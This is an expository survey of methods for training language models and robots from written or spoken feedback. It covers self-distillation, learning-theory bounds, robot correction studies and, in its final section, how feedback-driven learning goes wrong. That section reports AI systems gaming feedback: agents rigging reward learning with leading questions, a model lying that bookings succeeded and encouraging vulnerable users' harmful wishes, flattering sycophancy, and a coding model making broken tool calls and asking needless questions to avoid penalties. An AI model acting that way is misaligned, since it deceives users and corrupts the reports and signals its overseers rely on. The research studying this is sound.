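Both methods did very well on puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. They gained only a few points on MATH500 and AIME, two sets of competition maths problems.

The partner was a language model with 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so part of the improvement may be knowledge learned from a much stronger model. A person correcting an already capable agent might have less to teach it.

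Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They replaced each critique with one sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct, which is scalar feedback written out in words. Self-distillation worked less well with this sentence than with the full critiques, on both Knights and Knaves and maths. With ordinary two-attempt RL, the choice of feedback made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, because little of what the model learned with that method carried over to them.

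### Why words can teach faster than rewards

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out how much faster an agent can learn from words than from rewards. In the paper's main example, an agent must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps, choosing each step from a set $S$. It earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. The third column of the table gives the rough size of the problem when $S$ contains 10 possible steps and $L = 5$, ignoring constant factors.

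| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step was the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

An agent that receives only a reward has to search through whole solutions, like someone trying every combination on a lock. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can work on one step at a time and needs at most about ten tries for each. If the partner also supplies the correction, the number of possible steps no longer matters.

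Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by what they call the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the agent gets feedback on all the earlier ones. They prove that if the feedback distinguishes any two theories that predict different rewards, learning from it is no harder than learning from the rewards themselves. Uninformative feedback, such as random text, makes the dimension infinite.

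The proofs rely on three assumptions. The agent must be able to work out the reward for any action from a theory of the task, and to tell whether a piece of feedback fits that theory. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no theory fits it better than the true one. A partner who consistently gave a false warning, like the one about green blocks in the video-game study, would break the last assumption.

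The HELiX algorithm keeps all the theories that still fit the feedback. If one action is best under every remaining theory, the agent takes it. Otherwise it tries the best action under the most optimistic theory. Over $T$ attempts, its regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ multiplied by the square root of the dimension and by a factor that depends on the number of theories. A version built on a language model earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model reasoning in the usual way.

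HELiX never changes the model's weights. The theory explains why a critique can lead an agent to the right answer quickly, but not whether the agent will retain what it learned in its next conversation.

### Marking the first answer token by token

If knowing where a mistake lies is worth so much, a training method should try to find the place. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which doesn't need a second answer at all. The model writes one answer and receives feedback $f$. The same model then reads the feedback and goes back over its original answer, calculating how likely it would now be to write each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

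$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything written before that token.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. Its code stops just before $n + 1$, so the list includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The advantage of that token is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, about −2.2. If the function's name is equally likely before and after, its advantage is zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, so it would penalise the harmless ones too.

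Training minimises the gap between the model's predictions without feedback and its predictions with feedback:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each update treats the predictions with feedback as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the divergence by learning to ignore the feedback.

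On competitive programming problems, where a program reported error messages and failed tests, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Its advantage grew with model size, presumably because larger models are better at working out what an error message implies.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score. They used the model's own successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. SDPO still scored higher on average, 70.2% to 66.6%. Some of its benefit therefore comes from grading individual tokens and doesn't depend on anything a partner writes.

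### Where self-distillation falls short

A person usually corrects a single attempt, which is harder to learn from. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO's performance declined when the model had one attempt per task and only raw feedback from the environment. Performance recovered when the model first had to explain how its reasoning had led to the failure and keep the lessons. It then did better than ordinary SDPO did with eight attempts per task.

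Self-distillation can also teach a model to sound more certain than it should. A model that has seen the right answer has little reason to express doubt or say that a step needs checking, and training teaches it to write the same way when it hasn't seen the answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing these expressions of doubt too strongly can make reasoning substantially worse, even if every training example is correct.

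The teacher and student may also disagree about tokens that have nothing to do with the feedback if they are not exactly the same model. Hübotter and colleagues, for instance, average the teacher's weights over past versions of the student to keep training stable. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the teacher's predictions with and without the feedback, so that the student learns only from the change the feedback caused.

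Li and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 maths problems and tested it on eight benchmarks. The two feedback methods, critique prediction and SDPO, averaged 39.1 and 38.8, slightly below the 39.6 of GRPO, which uses plain rewards. Li and colleagues' own method, MulFeRL, reached 46.3. They were promoting it and may not have tuned the other methods as carefully as their inventors would have, but the result shows that the large gains on puzzles do not necessarily carry over to other models and tasks.

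Companies have adopted the technique anyway. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model by inserting a short hint at the point where the model had gone wrong and using the model's predictions with the hint as the teacher. For example, if the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might be a reminder of which tools are available, according to TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026).

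### From one user's reply to a training update

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal assistant on users' replies while people continue to use it. For example, if the assistant edits a document without opening it first, the user might reply, "you should have checked the file first." Users' replies are messier than the clear error messages from programs that run code, and many contain no correction.

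1. A judge model reads the assistant's action and the user's reply. It votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the score. Here the score is −1.
2. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge rewrites it as a short hint, such as "read the file before editing it". A reply like "thanks, looks good" would produce a score but no hint.
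3. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the assistant would now be to write each token.
4. It updates the assistant with a loss that combines the score and the hint.

For each token $i$, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_{\text{score}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{score}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}},$$

with both weights normally set to 1. The first part makes the whole action less likely because its score was negative. The second part changes individual tokens, much as SDPO does, but limits how far any hint can push them.

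In an invented example with two possible next tokens, the assistant gives "edit" a probability of 0.7 and "read" 0.2 without the hint, and 0.1 and 0.8 with it. The differences in log-probability are about −1.9 and +1.4, which the system caps at −1 and +1. It then multiplies them by each token's share of the two original probabilities, 0.78 and 0.22, so "edit" gets −0.78 and "read" gets +0.22. In a separate test on tool use, half of the answers eventually ran into the length limit when the differences weren't capped, compared with a fifth when they were.

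When the judge proposes several hints, the system picks the one that changes the assistant's most likely tokens the least, because a vague or irrelevant hint can shift the whole style of an answer and make training unstable.

### Ten sessions with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL with three users, all played by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each session began with a fixed request that did not mention these preferences. The assistant passed when its first reply met the user's preferences in three sessions in a row, so this directly tests whether it had internalised them. The table gives the number of sessions needed, averaged over five runs.

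| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee store information about the user and add it to later prompts instead of training the model. OpenClaw-RL was clearly faster than either when all three users shared a model, but had no real advantage when each user had a separate one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three sets of preferences are related, so that learning one helps with the others. The users also asked for different kinds of work, so the request itself indicated which style the shared model should use. Two people with opposite preferences for the same task would be a harder test.

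On average, training on hints alone took about twice as many sessions as training on scores alone when the users shared a model, and about 1.4 times as many when each had a separate one. Wang and colleagues explain that every judged reply produces a score but only some contain a usable correction. The judge derived the score from the user's words rather than from a simple thumbs-up. The quality of the hints also mattered in a test with a larger model, where scores combined with well-chosen hints took about 12.5 sessions, scores combined with randomly chosen hints took 16.1, and scores alone took 15.8.

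The preferences in this experiment were easy to check. The teaching assistant, for example, rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens. Real preferences are often harder to define, so the judge's interpretation of them would matter more. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) suggests that written comments can train the judge too. A smaller judge model recovered about 80% of the performance gap whether it learned from an expert's comments alone or from the comments together with the expert's scores and reasoning. The expert was another language model, but the result is promising for human experts, who may find it easier to write comments than to assign consistent scores.

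### Corrections from real users

People write many corrections without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried a request again and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% were attempts with feedback.

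*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to these conversations, treating the user's next message as feedback on the model's previous answer. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Training makes those words less likely. If the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the model's predictions barely change, so it learns almost nothing.

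One argument for this method is that it trains the model towards what the user wants. Under idealised assumptions about how users respond, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. This holds only if users' replies reflect what they value, and users can also encourage misleading or harmful answers.

The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, also on 14,000 chosen at random.

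| Benchmark (Qwen3-8B) | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general helpfulness | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. A smaller model's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but the model got slightly worse at maths and coding. The gains don't come from copying the logged answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

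The people in these conversations were correcting older ChatGPT models, so the newer models learned from complaints about mistakes they had not made. The researchers then tested an ongoing exchange with simulated users and found strong steerability, at least in writing style. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

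Jin and colleagues have a model rewrite its answer in line with the user's reply, then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They discard any rewrite that a reward model scores lower than the original, in case the user's advice was bad. But they also replace ChatGPT's answers with new ones from the model they are training while keeping the users' replies, so a complaint that an answer was too long may follow a short one.

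For maths, simulated users pointed out which step was wrong without saying how to fix it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This feedback roughly matches the second type in the analysis by Xu and colleagues, though the improvement was far from exponential.

Jin and colleagues also found that users' preferences differ. In a sample of 5,000, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred detailed ones. Training a single model on everyone's corrections would teach it conflicting preferences, so they give the model a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that user's earlier conversations.

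Cursor has gone furthest in training on live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company collects users' reactions to its coding model, trains on them and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the trained version received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written, and the engineers had to change the reward. Unlike the logged conversations, these reactions came from people using the model being trained. But Cursor converts the reactions into scalar rewards before training, and did not report a comparison with training on the full text of what people wrote.

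## Correcting robots in words while they act

Someone correcting a robot may have to speak while its arm is moving, about objects the robot must pick out for itself, whereas a coding assistant's text will still be there a minute later. "Move it a bit to the left" leaves open which object to move, whose left the speaker means, how far to go and how fast. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* that two people may want different movements when they use such words. Even a clearer instruction, such as "Open the fridge door", doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, as Ai, Amin and colleagues note in *π0.7* (2026).

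Unlike a correction in words, a push shows the exact direction and distance to move, but not the reason. A driver who steers a self-driving car away from a traffic cone may want to avoid cones, or may want to change lanes.

### Steering and explaining at once

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use each kind of correction to interpret the other. In their driving simulator, the car scores a route $\xi$ by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

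$$R(\xi) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)$$

The six features are speed, position in the lane, staying on the road, and distance from cones, other cars and puddles. The car can measure these features but must learn the weights $\theta_i$, which represent what the person values.

1. The car plans the route that scores best under its current weights.
2. The person turns the steering wheel and says something like "Stay away from the cones!" For each feature, the system calculates $\Delta\Phi_i$, the difference between the person's route and the car's plan.
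3. A language model reads the sentence together with these differences and marks which features the sentence is about.
4. A second request to the language model produces a proposed change $\mu_i$ to each weight and a confidence $m_i$ between 0 and 1.
5. The system updates each weight and the car plans again.

The update rule is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = 1.44\left(\frac{1 - m_i}{0.001 + m_i}\right)^2.$$

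Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty about the words. When the language model is confident, $\sigma_i^2$ is close to zero and the weight changes by about $\mu_i$. When confidence is low, $\sigma_i^2$ is large and the physical correction determines most of the change. $\Lambda_i$ is the weight's resistance to change, which is roughly 1 for features the sentence is about and roughly a million for the rest.

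In an example with invented figures, turning the wheel takes the car further from a cone but also out of its lane and closer to a puddle. The language model proposes raising the cone weight by 3, with a confidence of 0.8. The system caps any proposal at five times the physical change, which is 0.4 here, so it reduces the 3 to 2. With $\sigma^2 \approx 0.09$, the cone weight rises by $(0.09 \times 0.4 + 2)/1.09 \approx 1.87$.

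| Feature | Effect of turning the wheel | Change in weight, wheel only | Change in weight, wheel and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from cones | +0.4 | +0.40 | +1.87 |
| Position in lane | −0.3 | −0.30 | about 0 |
| Distance from puddles | −0.2 | −0.20 | about 0 |

From the steering correction alone, the car would also learn to give less weight to lanes and puddles, but the driver's sentence prevents this. If the language model's confidence had been only 0.2, the cone weight would have risen by 0.47, close to the increase from steering alone. Because of the cap, words can change a weight only if the physical correction affects that feature. A driver who steers around a cone without braking and says "and slow down" may therefore teach the car nothing about speed.

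### How well it worked with people

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated driver who gave four corrections. One baseline learned from the wheel alone, and another used the sentence only to choose which weights the wheel could change. The table shows the error in the learned weights, where lower is better.

| Scene | Wheel only | Sentence selects features | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
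| One cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in error of more than 70%, holds only in the two simplest scenes. In the busier ones, the error fell by 23% and 35% compared with the wheel alone.

Even vague words reduced the error, which averaged 0.51 across the scenes with the wheel alone, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone". When the language model was not given the wheel input, it could not identify what "Be careful" referred to, and the error was much higher.

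A third baseline gave the language model this information but based the update only on its proposal, ignoring the wheel. It did almost as well as QuickLAP in simulation and in a pilot study where 12 experts corrected a simulated robot arm. It did worse in the main study, where 15 non-experts used a real steering wheel to teach a simulated car. These participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't match any one feature. QuickLAP learned weights significantly closer to the target than either the wheel alone or the language-only version, and participants preferred it to both. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another's "cone" came out as "coin". QuickLAP handled both errors because it could weigh the words against the movement and had information about the scene, which contained a cone but no coin.

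Participants also rated QuickLAP higher than learning from the wheel alone on whether the robot had understood them and learned from their corrections. These questions made up the rating of how "understandable" the robot was, but they did not cover whether participants understood the robot. Ratings of predictability and ease of use did not differ significantly.

Participants taught the car a driving style they had been shown, so the study didn't test how well people can express their own preferences. Processing a correction took about three to six seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 40 to 80 metres. Like DECSTR, which is limited to nine facts about blocks, the car can learn only about features that engineers chose in advance.

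### Learning when a correction applies

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, remove some of that restriction by having a model write a new rule for each kind of correction. Their robot arm runs on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. If the robot tilts a mug while putting it down, a person takes over the controls, finishes the movement properly and adds a sentence such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model that can interpret images then writes a cost function of the form

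$$C = G\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\,C_{\text{task}}).$$

The gate $G$ is 1 when the correction applies, for example when the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ measures the fault, here the tilt of the mug. $C_{\text{task}}$ favours movements that make progress on the task, and $\lambda$ sets its importance.

The recording of the intervention helps supply details missing from the person's sentence. The system sets the threshold for too much tilt at the lowest fault level it measured, with the gate on, just before the person stepped in. It also checks that the fault was worse before the takeover than during it, and asks the model to revise the rule if not. From then on, whenever the fault passes the threshold, the robot considers several movements, predicts where each would leave the objects, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

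On a simulated coffee-mug task, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. Training the network to imitate the corrective movements produced a 28% success rate, with at least as many corrections. On a real arm, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages of its tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. Bahety and colleagues did not run their system without the sentences, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from them.

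A sentence paired with a physical correction is useful because it gives the reason for the movement. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) also pairs physical corrections with phrases, but a program generates each phrase from the direction the person moved the arm. These phrases can teach a robot to follow small verbal adjustments, but they cannot explain why the person intervened.

OopsieRecover also needs a good movement among its options, and it relies mostly on its network to generate one. *RoboPrompt* (2026) starts from the movement the person wants and gradually returns control to the network, because the right correction may be one the network would never produce.

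### Overriding the next command

A person can correct a robot with words alone if the robot can already carry out many small commands. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) divided control between two networks. Every four seconds, a high-level policy used camera images to choose a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turned the command into movements of two arms. A person watching could say "stop" and give a different command, which went straight to the low-level policy. The system saved these commands with the images that preceded them, and later trained the high-level policy to give the same commands itself in similar situations.

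The robot packed bags, prepared trail mix and cleaned plates. While people corrected it, success rates rose by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and stage. After the high-level policy was trained on the corrections, success rates without human help were 15 to 45 points higher than before. The policy had begun to issue its own corrections, such as an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying again. But the low-level policy did not change, so corrections could not teach the robot a movement it had never learned. Shi and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to further progress.

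Liang and colleagues used typed conversations instead. Thirty-five non-experts watched simulated robots and told a language model what to change, and the model wrote code that defined the robot's rewards. The researchers then trained the model on 299 successful conversations. On tasks it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 39.4% to 66.3%, and the average number of messages in successful conversations fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Before each reply, the trained model generated eight possible continuations of the conversation and used the reply from the one that reached success soonest. A version trained to write the final code immediately succeeded more often on the first message (41.7% versus 34.8%) but gained less from later corrections.

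The closest successor to Yell At Your Robot is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, whose team includes several of the same researchers. A person can talk the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team can then train a high-level policy on the coaching so that the robot does the task alone. Another model supplies details that words leave out by generating pictures of how the scene should look after the next step. These can show, for example, how the gripper should hold a handle. Since that model works from the same words and the current camera images, the pictures may show a sensible grip other than the one the person had in mind.

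*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the person with a model that watched the camera images and named the next step. In simulated kitchens, robots often stalled partway through long tasks even though they had the skills to continue. Naming the right step raised a stalled robot's chance of completing it within the time limit 4.6-fold, from about 3% to 13%, so most stayed stuck. Naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the whole task than keeping its original instruction.

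Tao and colleagues then collected the coached attempts that succeeded, replaced the coach's commands with the original instruction and trained the robot on them. This is similar to self-distillation in language models. After this training, the robot's success rate in new kitchens without a coach rose from 47.4% to 56.8%, compared with 51.9% after training on successes it had achieved alone. With a coach that could read the exact state of the simulation, it reached 59.3%. Without any training, having the image-based coach present lowered success to 41.9%. Its coaching still produced useful training data because the researchers kept only the attempts that succeeded.

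### Asking what went wrong

When a robot asks for a correction at the point of failure, the person doesn't have to explain which part of the task they mean. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes programs for a robot arm. In the user study, the system checked camera images after each step and, if the step had failed, asked the person for a correction, such as "grasp the cup from the top". The language model then used a log of the program's actions to find the code that caused the failure, rewrote it and saved the lesson as a written skill for later tasks.

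Chen and colleagues also compared corrections from a human expert with corrections from a model that could see the images. After up to five practice runs with the expert's corrections, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts across eight tasks, compared with 38% after practice with the model's corrections. The expert could see when a faulty depth reading had made the gripper let go too high above a surface. People could also draw on experience of how objects behave, as in "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip", though the robot must still decide how slowly to close it.

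Pointing would often show more quickly which object a person means, but there is less evidence for it than for pushing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot use gestures. In the study of the four-legged robot that requested help, supervisors did something similar by marking points on a map. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Lee, Salim and colleagues, summarises earlier research which found that pointing by the robot shortens interactions and reduces errors, but this is at best indirect support for letting people point.

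### What carried over to new situations

These systems store corrections in different places, and their designers tested them on different kinds of new situation.

| System | Source and number of corrections | What changed | Tested without further corrections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLAP | 15 non-experts; 12 experts giving three rounds each | Reward weights | The same scene |
| OopsieRecover | Human operator, 3–8 per task | Saved rules, with the network unchanged | The same tasks in new scenes |
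| Yell At Your Robot | Operators without a robotics background, 292–2,028 recorded segments per task | High-level policy | The same tasks |
| CoachSI | A model, at every short burst of movement | Policy | The same tasks in new kitchens |
| ARCHITECT | Six participants, about five requests per trial at first | Saved skills, with the model unchanged | A second, related task |

Liang and colleagues' work is not in the table because their test tasks still allowed corrections. Their model improved on new tasks, and even on two types of robot absent from its training data, where success rose by 31.5 percentage points. It had learned how to respond to corrections, which is more general than remembering any one of them.

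In the ARCHITECT study, participants first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table. The robot then had to stand a box upright on a shelf. With no saved skills and no help, it failed for all six participants. With the skills saved from the first task, it succeeded for four of them. When participants could also correct the robot during the second task, the saved skills cut the average number of requests from 4.67 to 0.83. The two failures both involved participants who had given only one correction on the first task. When the robot happened to grasp the cup successfully, nobody corrected its grasp, so it saved no lesson about grasping. This suggests that a lucky success can leave a gap in what the robot learns, though six people are too few to say how reliable the pattern is.

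OopsieRecover needed only one correction to learn to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle, and it avoided the handle in all ten new scenes. The experimenters drove the robot towards the handle each time, so the test measured whether OopsieRecover could prevent one known accident, not whether it could finish the job. On the real arm, its advantage over the uncorrected network was statistically clear in the original setting and in new scenes, but not when objects had only moved within the same scene.

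The operators in Yell At Your Robot had also controlled the robot by hand to record its original training examples, so they knew its abilities and which commands it was likely to understand. Someone new to the robot might need more attempts to find words that work.

Where a correction is stored also affects how easily a person can remove it if it turns out to be wrong. A person can delete a bad skill from ARCHITECT's library or discard one of OopsieRecover's rules, but a high-level policy trained on hundreds of spoken commands has no single entry to remove.

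## How steering by language goes wrong

An agent that learns from people can change what they tell it, which may make a wrong lesson harder to notice and undo. If a gripper earns more reward when its partner is pleased, it may learn to please the partner instead of looking after the plants. People can also distort an agent's learning by accident, when they stop it at a bad moment, make mistakes or disagree with each other, and a few may do so on purpose.

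### Choosing the question to get the answer

Suppose a robot gripper asks a person what to do and adopts the answer as its reward function. It is good at moving lamps and bad at growing plants, so it expects to earn, say, 10 points if the person chooses lamps and 1 point if they choose plants. It can ask an open question, "What should I do?", or a leading one, "Shall I move the lamp?", which a polite person will usually agree to.

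| Question | Chance the person chooses lamps | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 20% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Leading | 80% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 |

The gripper gains 5.4 points by asking the leading question, although the person needs the same thing either way. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call this kind of learning process *riggable*. They study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. The value of a policy $\pi$ to such an agent is

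$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R(h),$$

where $h$ is the full record of what the agent did and observed, $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability that it ends up with reward function $R$ after that record, and $R(h)$ is the reward that function gives. The policy affects how well the agent does and also which reward function it learns.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent can expect to learn,

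$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy. In the example, this would hold if the person chose lamps 20% of the time however the gripper phrased the question. Both questions would then be worth 2.8, and the gripper would gain nothing by leading the person.

Armstrong and colleagues show how strong the incentive can be, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother always says banker, the father always says doctor, and the child adopts whatever answer it hears. Banking is easier, so it is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. Asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career counts. The child still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 points from doing so and only 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would score higher whichever career counted (10 against 9 for banking, 1 against 0 for medicine).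 An agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way.

The researchers then trained agents in a small grid containing both parents, money for a banker to collect and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody gave each career equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reward depended only on what the mother would say if asked.

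| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Reward it expected | Its correct reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

These behaviours are also warning signs. The agent asked a question whose answer was already certain, avoided one whose answer would lower its reward, and chose the more convenient person to ask.

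The process in the last row of the table is unriggable, since both parents are equally likely to say banker, but the agent still did badly. Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally earns a reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards to earn one if its side loses. Either way, the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent does best by swapping the rewards and losing on purpose.

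This cannot happen if the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, a stronger condition under which the correct reward function depends only on facts the agent cannot change, and people's answers are evidence about those facts. A gripper that learned this way would treat a "yes" to its leading question as weak evidence. The pragmatic listener in the mushroom experiment similarly uses words as evidence about values that were fixed before it acted, though it can still misjudge the speaker.

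Designers can also make a process uninfluenceable by defining the reward by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to follow whatever instructions people put in an envelope an hour from now can gain by writing the instructions itself. Tampering with the envelope achieves nothing if the agent must instead follow the instructions people would have put there had they never switched it on.

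People who talk to an agent while it learns usually want to be able to change its goals, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". A process the agent cannot influence requires designers to settle much more in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

### Learning to please

An agent can exploit this incentive without understanding its partner, because trial and error can find whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error,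 so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to encourage harmful habits, leave out risks and agree with extreme political views.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that the model learned it. They therefore ran a harder test in a therapy-like setting, where only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

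This is hard to detect from outside. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often barely changed, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on, but usually only the developer can do that.

The attempted remedies were only partly successful. Adding safety training data, even when it made up three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look safer on benchmarks. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder to spot.

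These users were simulated, but OpenAI had a similar problem with real ones. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI released the changes together, the case does not show how much the ratings contributed.

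The automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, and that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative.

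Ratings of another company's model, Claude, show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with "disempowerment potential", which might weaken a person's own judgement or control, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But people rated whole conversations, and we can't know how they would have rated different replies.

Cursor's coding model learned to avoid bad feedback. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The agent in the grid that asked neither parent behaved similarly. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. The model also developed a habit of asking needless clarifying questions, which they noticed because it was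 making fewer edits.

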